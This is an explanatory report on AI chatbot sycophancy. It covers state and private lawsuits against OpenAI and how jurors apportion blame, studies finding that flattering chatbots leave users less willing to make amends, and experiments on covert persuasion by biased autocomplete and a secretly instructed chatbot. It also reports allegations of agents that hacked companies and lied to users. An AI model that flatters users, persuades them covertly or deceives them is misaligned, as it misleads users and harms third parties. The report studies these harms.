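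The suits from October 2026 allege harms that are no less serious. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced three, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over damage to mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. The exception that month was a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Data collection fits a class action better than flattery does, because a company can collect data in the same way from every child.

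### Flattery as a design defect

Plaintiffs in these cases usually use sycophancy to explain how the injury happened. The Florida Attorney General calls it a design feature that draws users into longer conversations, which give OpenAI more training data and more customers for its more expensive subscriptions. As evidence, the state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the model told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no".

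The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because many questions deserve a yes and the ratio counts them together with the rest. Florida's claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose is also doubtful. What is known about the April 2025 update suggests that the flattery was a side effect of training on users' approval. A design-defect claim does not require proof of bad intent, but such proof would help Florida if it sought punitive damages.

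The dates are also a problem. Florida connects several deaths and delusions to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned the update of late April 2025. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update, and Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. If flattery contributed to both cases, it was the ordinary flattery of versions that OpenAI considered acceptable.

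Florida argues the design defect in three ways:

- Ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm or violence, or to cause cognitive decline or addiction in teenagers.
- The dangers of the design outweigh its benefits.
- OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features.

The third argument has some support on flattery, since OpenAI took only about a day to restore a less flattering model. The defence can reply that a less flattering chatbot may also be colder, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they told models to put accuracy first.

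The first argument depends on severe outcomes. Florida argues that consumers do not expect suicide or addiction to result from using ChatGPT, but it does not argue that an agreeable chatbot would surprise anyone. A user whom ChatGPT had only encouraged in a mediocre decision would need another way to show that the product was more dangerous than people expect.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

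If such a case reaches a jury, the jurors may have to divide the fault between the company and the people involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how they might do it. They recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented incidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

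In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. They blamed it more often when the researchers had included the company in the chain of causes. Participants gave the AI some blame in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

Three participants had given identical answers about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, they redistributed the AI's 15% in different ways. The last column assumes a $100,000 injury and a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

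| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted some of the AI's share to the victim, the user or both. Much of this was rescaling, as in the second row. When Nguyen and colleagues accounted for rescaling, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still moved extra blame away from the company. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, but a plaintiff loses money from either kind of shift.

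In most sycophancy cases the victim and the user would be the same person. Adding the victim and user columns together gives that person 45%, 53% or 70% of the fault. Many American states deny all compensation to plaintiffs whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, so in those states the second and third participants' allocations would have left this plaintiff with nothing. The experiment didn't include such a case, though, and jurors might be more lenient towards one person than towards two.

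The weight-loss case comes closest to bad advice from a chatbot. In the second round, participants gave the victim an average of 64% of the fault. The researchers wrote the story so that the company did not contribute to the harm and the AI recommended seeing a doctor. The result therefore does not cover every case of harmful advice, but many chatbots include similar recommendations with their advice.

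In a third round, the researchers randomly assigned participants different legal rules for turning percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result as they typed. A small change in the percentages could sometimes preserve the victim's compensation or make the company pay for everyone, but only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, including one that moved in the opposite direction. This suggests that a sympathetic plaintiff cannot count on jurors to adjust the percentages to reach a desired payout. However, the participants judged alone from a paragraph of text, without the lawyers, witnesses and jury deliberation of a real trial.

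### What a state does not have to prove

A public authority can avoid several of these obstacles by suing over deceptive or unfair business practices under consumer-protection law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents an earlier case by Kentucky as a template other states could adapt to their own laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, also naming its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

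Four of Florida's ten counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The state therefore doesn't need to find a particular Floridian who read a safety claim, believed it and was harmed. To show that a practice is unfair, Florida relies on a three-part test. The practice must cause substantial injury, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it.

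| | Private negligence claim | Florida: deceptive practice | Florida: unfair practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | The plaintiff's own | Likely detriment to a reasonable consumer | Substantial injury to consumers |
| Causal link | But-for cause of that injury | No proof that a named person relied on the claim | Between the practice and consumers' injury |
| Company's state of mind | Lack of reasonable care | For penalties, it knew or should have known | For penalties, it knew or should have known |
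| Money | The proven loss | Up to $10,000 for each wilful violation | Up to $10,000 for each wilful violation |

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $1 million if the court counts each of 100 misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counts each of a million Florida users who saw them. Either way, the court need not put a dollar value on a user's distress or lost judgment, and a penalty on the larger scale could deter a company even when no victim would sue.

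Florida filed in state court and disclaimed any federal claim, so the limits that *TransUnion* set on suits in federal court do not apply. The state seeks penalties, damages, and permanent orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also seeks an order forbidding OpenAI to collect data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

The suit addresses a more diffuse harm than any of the private cases above. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT weakens users' critical thinking and that OpenAI concealed the risk of cognitive decline. The passages making these claims cite studies but name no Floridian who has suffered such a decline. A private plaintiff could hardly proceed on that basis, but a state may be able to under the deception test if it can show that OpenAI should have known of the risk and that its silence was likely to mislead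 people.

Sycophancy is less prominent in Florida's legal claims than in its account of events. The lists of unfair and deceptive practices include missing age checks, inadequate safety testing, features that encourage compulsive use, and a false appearance of human emotion, but they don't include excessive agreement by name. Florida could still argue that flattery is one of the features that encourage compulsive use. If a court accepted this, it would be restraining flattery because flattery keeps people talking, and OpenAI could comply by adding reminders to take a break, without making its models more candid.

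### The other public suits, and OpenAI's reply

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. California sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

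The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix found that most of the examples of harm are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for paranoid beliefs. Other examples are poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

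In a more dramatic allegation of misalignment, the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked into other companies and lied to users. Iowa has a separate count on how the company tests such agents. The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would be closer to advance regulation than to an ordinary remedy for false advertising, and it would leave judges to decide what counts as alignment, which researchers have not settled.

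OpenAI points to the protections it has already built. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes the company's call for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average is weak evidence about the rare users who talk to it for hours, on whom the complaints concentrate. It would matter more in a case about slight effects on everyone, but no state has made that its main claim.

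In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate this version. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

In a private suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free speech defence, which a victim's widow has asked the court to reject, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The first two arguments have less force in a consumer-protection suit, where the question is whether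 OpenAI told the public the truth about its product. Free speech remains a serious issue there, especially if a state challenges the content of ChatGPT's replies and not only OpenAI's advertising.

### The precedent of Meta

The eight states are using a method that already worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

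Also in August, Meta settled claims that nearly every state had brought over harm to children. Meta could pay up to $18 billion, according to Newsroom America, though news reports often call this an $18 billion settlement. Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to its platforms. The agreement binds only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

New Mexico's verdict is most useful to the states suing OpenAI, because it rested on what a company had told the public about safety. The jury was not asked whether to punish a company for making people slightly worse at thinking, or for telling them what they wanted to hear, so the verdict does not show that a jury would.

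### Do tobacco and opioids disprove the gap?

The record of large public lawsuits is the best argument that courts can reach diffuse harm. Almost every state sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s, and in 1998 cigarette makers promised 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. Companies that made and sold opioids later agreed to pay more than $50 billion. Individual victims of both industries had struggled to win because they had chosen to use the product and their illnesses could have had other causes.

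The states avoided that difficulty by suing over their own losses, including what they had spent treating sick smokers. The same approach could work for the hypothetical chatbot that raised injuries from 100 to 120 per 100,000 users, where no injured person could win on group rates alone. If a state paid $10,000 to treat each injury, the 20 extra cases would have cost it $200,000, and it could prove this without identifying which patients the chatbot had injured.

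Public nuisance, which Florida and California both allege, may be an even better fit, since it concerns harm to a whole community. Courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of prescription opioids.

The gap is therefore narrower than it looks from the private cases. A public authority can sue over harms spread across many people if those harms can be counted. Lung cancer and overdoses were both widespread and serious, and each victim had a diagnosis and a bill for treatment. A state pays nothing when a chatbot shifts its residents' opinions or encourages them in a quarrel, so it has no comparable loss to claim. Social media is a closer parallel, because compulsive use and low mood are harder to measure than tumours, but even those suits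 concentrated on children and on what Meta had told their parents.

Relying on false safety claims also limits what these suits can achieve, because a company can cure a deception by changing what it says. OpenAI could advertise less confidently and warn that ChatGPT tends to agree with people, without changing the model. To challenge the flattery itself, a state would have to show that it is unfair, which again requires proving substantial injury. OpenAI would answer that users can avoid the problem by asking for criticism, and the state would have to show that most people do not know they need to.

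Litigation is also slow. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Florida cited the episode in court 13 months later. The 1998 tobacco settlement came more than 40 years after the first strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer. A chatbot's maker may replace its model several times before a judge rules on the first version.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Even a failed lawsuit can reveal information, because during discovery each side must hand over relevant documents, including internal messages and test results that no outsider has seen. The tobacco cases made millions of pages public, some of which showed that companies had privately acknowledged risks they denied in public.

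When Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury. A few weeks later, the Florida Attorney General quoted them as evidence that executives had been thinking about profit since 2017. A dispute about corporate structure thus produced evidence for a consumer safety case, though neither side in the dispute had any reason to intend that.

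Extensive discovery normally begins only if a suit survives the first attempts to dismiss it. Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement such as the one in *Garcia* can end the process before a public trial. Plaintiffs therefore rely on other sources at the start. Florida built much of its complaint from journalism, published research and statements by former employees.

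Discovery can uncover only what a company has recorded. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plaintiff who demanded results from one would have received nothing. OpenAI's frank account of the update that made ChatGPT more flattering is now evidence against it, and its lawyers may advise it to write less next time. Chat logs don't depend on such decisions because the service creates them automatically. With proper privacy protections, an expert could compare millions of them to see whether flattery had increased and what users did next. But a court will order disclosure on that scale only if it bears on a claim, and the present claims are mostly about suicides, violence and what OpenAI told parents.

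The suits may also influence legislation. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's case, whether or not the state wins, is likely to give other plaintiffs an example to follow and to show lawmakers which alleged problems with chatbots might call for a law.

The remedy will determine how much protection ordinary users gain. If courts or settlements lead OpenAI to train its models to agree with users less, everyone who uses them will benefit, including people who haven't been injured. But a company can also reduce its liability by detecting users in crisis and treating them differently. OpenAI's parental controls, break reminders and teenage version are mostly of this second kind. They could prevent some of the deaths that lead to lawsuits while leaving the model just as flattering to an adult who asks about a business plan.

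## Advice that makes people surer they are right

Most of the lawsuits so far concern people in crisis, whereas Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary people in everyday conflicts. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, first measures how often chatbots side with someone who describes what they have done. It then reports three experiments on how this affects the person's view of a conflict.

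### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first set was 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from a professional columnist or a highly rated Reddit comment. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts whose top comment said the poster was in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements that mention doing something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

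| Prompts | Humans who sided with the user | Models that did, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Posters the forum had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions | No human answers | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, where 49% is the difference in percentage points. On requests for advice, the models took the user's side more than twice as often as people did.

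For the first and third sets, GPT-4o classified each reply as explicit approval of the user's action, explicit disapproval, implicit approval, or neutral. The percentages count only the two explicit categories. Two human annotators had agreed on 84% of replies when choosing between those two, but on only 49% when using all four. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that GPT-5 took an explicit position on only 502 of about 6,400 harmful statements and approved of 284. Its approval rate is therefore 57%, but only 4% of all its replies were explicit approvals. Counting every reply to the requests for advice lowers the rates for both models and humans, though all except two of the models still explicitly approved more often than people did.

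The forum result is weaker than it looks. The human figure is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, and some commenters may well have defended the poster. The models had to choose between two labels, and a coin toss would also have cleared about half of the posters, so the result doesn't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly. The requests for advice are better evidence because the models' answers to them leaned so heavily one way.

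In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published in *Science* in July, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that popular comments and expert advice may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too. In a reply quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Cheng and colleagues argued that strangers with no stake in a conflict are a reasonable comparison and that judgments from paid online workers had given similar results. They accepted that people close to the advice-seeker might answer differently, and that nobody knows whether this would widen or narrow the gap between chatbots and humans. Meng's objection matters more for deciding whether chatbots are unusually flattering than for the experiments, which test what the flattery does.

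### Three experiments on quarrels

The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas in his brother's house that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of the holiday. Some participants read a reply telling the man that he had been as cautious as he could, while others read that he had been inconsiderate. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves.

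In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. They told both not to suggest an apology unless the user asked about one. The flattery was realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations, endorsed users' actions nearly as often as the flattering version did.

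| Flattering reply compared with critical reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, 25% was about one point on the seven-point scale and 10% was half a point, so the second figure does not mean that 10% fewer people would apologise. The imagined disputes probably had larger effects because participants knew only a paragraph about them, whereas people have already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Participants in those two experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the flattering one.

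One likely reason is that the flattering chatbot focused on the user. It mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical version did.

Writing the reply in the voice of a close friend, rather than in a plain tone, made no significant difference to either judgment. Participants who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted its source less than those who were told it came from a person, but the reply influenced both groups equally.

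*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger labels. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot, some of them with a banner on screen throughout. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might validate users even when they were wrong made people trust it a little less. The warning did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the study could not rule out a small benefit. If OpenAI responded to a failure-to-warn suit by adding such a banner, the flattery would probably still influence users.

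Cheng and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after a single conversation and did not follow up to see who apologised. Their participants were English speakers in the United States with an average age of 38, and other cultures have different expectations about apology. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* (2026), the computer scientist Mikel Galar called the evidence solid but wanted it tested on more varied people and uses.

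### What a neutral adviser would have changed

A more serious limit is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. The 25% difference is therefore between people whom one chatbot supported and people whom another condemned. Suppose the average score was 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. If people with no advice would have scored 4.7, each chatbot moved the average by half a point. If they would have scored 5.2, the whole difference came from the criticism.

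The live chat also can't show who was mistaken, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. The critical chatbot found fault with everyone, so it may have persuaded some people to make apologies they did not owe.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did build a neutral chatbot, using a second model to remove validating language from the first model's replies. In one test, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism caused part of the effect in the earlier experiments, although the two teams did not measure quite the same things.

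The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, but now felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by those people. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, friends and relatives lose something even without a quarrel, and the difference in satisfaction, a fifth of a point, is too small for any one of them to notice.

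The most direct conflicting evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who did include a group with no chatbot. Before each economic decision, participants said which way they were leaning. If flattery hardens people's views, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot. Instead, the ordinary, moderately sycophantic chatbot brought them closer by 0.22 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's choices vary). Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot that the experimenters had made more sycophantic did not move participants significantly in either direction. In this experiment, flattery cancelled most of the benefit of advice but left people no more extreme than if they had received no advice.

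Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice helped because it contained information. Participants who talked to the ordinary chatbot were more accurate on questions with a right answer, and frequent AI users' choices converged more, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery. But the participants were doing tasks such as estimating a tax bill, pricing a lottery ticket or dividing money with a stranger. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side's account, so it can supply fewer missing facts. The finding is good evidence against a general claim that sycophantic advice distorts decisions, but much weaker evidence about personal conflicts, such as whether someone will apologise to a sister.

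A study of spoken conversation also found that flattery had little to do with changes of mind. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. About three-quarters then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for around ten minutes, while the rest recorded their views alone. When told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, the model moved people almost one point towards that view on an 11-point scale. When told to hold the opposite view, it moved them 0.4 points the other way. With no instruction, it still moved them 0.4 points towards "not far enough".

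An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human coders, rated between 87% and 98% of the conversations in each group as sycophantic. Opinions changed no more in the sycophantic conversations than in the others. But people in the sycophantic ones felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive.

Only about 40 conversations lacked sycophancy, so the comparison is imprecise. It could have missed an effect of half a point, which is larger than the effect of the model with no instruction. The researchers also observed the flattery rather than assigning it at random. And a view about feminism differs from a view of one's own behaviour. A chatbot that argues against someone's politics while complimenting them may change their mind through its arguments, but in a personal quarrel, telling someone they did nothing wrong is often both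 the compliment and the argument.

These studies support a narrower claim than the headlines made. People who are told they were right feel more in the right, and are less inclined to make amends, than people who are told they were wrong. How much of this effect a court could attribute to flattery depends on what the user would have been told otherwise.

### Satisfied customers

Competition may not punish a model for flattering its users, as it normally punishes a product that serves its buyers badly. Participants in these experiments rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and after the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the same model again. They also trusted it more, and some described it as fair or objective. In the experiment that varied the stated source, flattery most strongly affected people who thought their adviser was objective.

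Ratings like these can feed back into training, as they did with the April 2025 update. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, slightly disliked extra sycophancy. The two results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared support with even more support, while the other team compared support with condemnation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots. Of these people, 54.6% preferred the flattering chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that replies generally seemed less warm once they became openly sycophantic, except in cases of conflict in personal relationships, where the most extreme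 flattery seemed warmer again.

Competition therefore probably keeps flattery near the level that users enjoy, and Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that current models are already close to it. That gives some protection against another model as fawning as the one OpenAI withdrew. It doesn't protect the person the user is quarrelling with, who neither pays for the model nor rates its answers. A developer that made its model more even-handed would lose users, while much of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers.

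### The person who never gets an apology

Suppose the Christmas quarrel were real. The husband asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong, it tells him he did not, and he never apologises to his sister-in-law.

He has no complaint, because he asked for an opinion, liked the answer and may never learn that it was poor. If he later regrets his silence, he will probably blame himself.

She has lost more, but she knows only that he has not apologised. The conversation that would explain why is in his account. If she sued, she could ask a court to order its disclosure, but she has no reason to sue until she has seen it. Even if he showed it to her, distress alone is seldom enough for a negligence claim, and no one has a legal right to an apology. A few American states still let a husband or wife sue an outsider who deliberately broke up their marriage, but that claim would not help a sister-in-law.

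She would also fail on causation, by a rough calculation from the messages in the imagined disputes. Of every 100 people who read the flattering reply, 50 neither apologised nor admitted fault, compared with 25 of every 100 who read the critical reply. The relative risk of receiving no apology is therefore 2, so the probability that the flattery was responsible is 50%, but she needs more than that. Even this comparison favours her, because it assumes that a less flattering chatbot would have condemned him. If a neutral one would have left 40 people in 100 unapologetic (an invented figure), the relative risk falls to 1.25 and the probability to 20%.

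The transcript would not show whether he would have apologised without the reassurance, and he may not know himself.

A public authority such as Florida could sue without finding the husband's sister-in-law, but the unfairness test Florida relies on requires substantial injury to consumers. The husband is the consumer here, and he is content. A court might not count her injury at all, because she never used the product.

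## Persuasion that users do not notice

The husband in the Christmas quarrel at least knew he was asking a chatbot for its opinion. People can also pick up opinions from software they are using for something else, such as drafting an essay or planning a trip. Two teams published experiments on this in 2026, and their results look contradictory. One found a large shift in opinion after a single writing task, while the other found a tiny shift after eight weeks.

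### Autocomplete with an opinion

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote unaided, while others used an editor that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Each was about 24 words long and could be accepted by pressing tab. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided.

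A third group read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without autocomplete. Their opinions shifted less than those of the people who had autocomplete, so new information cannot explain the whole shift. Roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The suggestions again shifted opinions in the direction of their slant, while the opinions of people who wrote unaided did not change.

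Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in their views. Warning labels similarly did little against flattering chatbots. The participants would also make poor witnesses in a lawsuit, because most would testify that the software's suggestions were fair.

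The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. They also can't say why it happens. The writers may have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, or inferred their opinions from what they had written. Or the model's arguments may still have been fresh in their minds, in which case the effect would probably fade quickly.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

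*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a ChatGPT-like chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

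For the next eight weeks, one group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a confidential instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on topics like jobs, taxes or poverty. A second model flagged replies that ended with a paragraph clumsily bringing up basic income, and the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

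| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is small and uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD, and seven weekly surveys during the treatment detected no effect. Dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison, because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

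The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The researchers chose it because it relates to everyday subjects, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

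Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company "needs to engage in overt persuasion" to have a meaningful effect, and that overt persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. Although their chatbot was restrained, people in the covert group still rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for how much it tried to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. The payments may have kept them using it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company that persuaded users covertly would lose customers.

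### How models persuade when they do it openly

Most research on AI persuasion uses conversations in which the model argues openly for a position. In the largest study from 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The conversations typically shifted their views by around 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the initial shift.

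The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all set-ups. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When told to make up information, a model made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly. An ordinary update can also change persuasiveness and accuracy together. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size were released seven months apart. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage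 points lower.

Another large study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), had models argue for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

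*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than both champion debaters and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The models also raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as the canvassers did. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

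Developers can reduce persuasion that depends on falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could both raise and lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, but became far less effective at promoting one when told to give only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. An instruction to be accurate would do little against a chatbot that mentions only accurate points that favor one side. The covert instruction about basic income did not require the chatbot to state anything false, so a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with its replies.

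### Why the two results differ

The autocomplete suggestions moved people's views nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as the overt conversation moved them on basic income. Most people did not notice the bias in the suggestions, so persuasion can work without being obvious. Both experiments had people concentrate on the issue, whereas the covert chatbot could try to persuade its users only when the issue came up.

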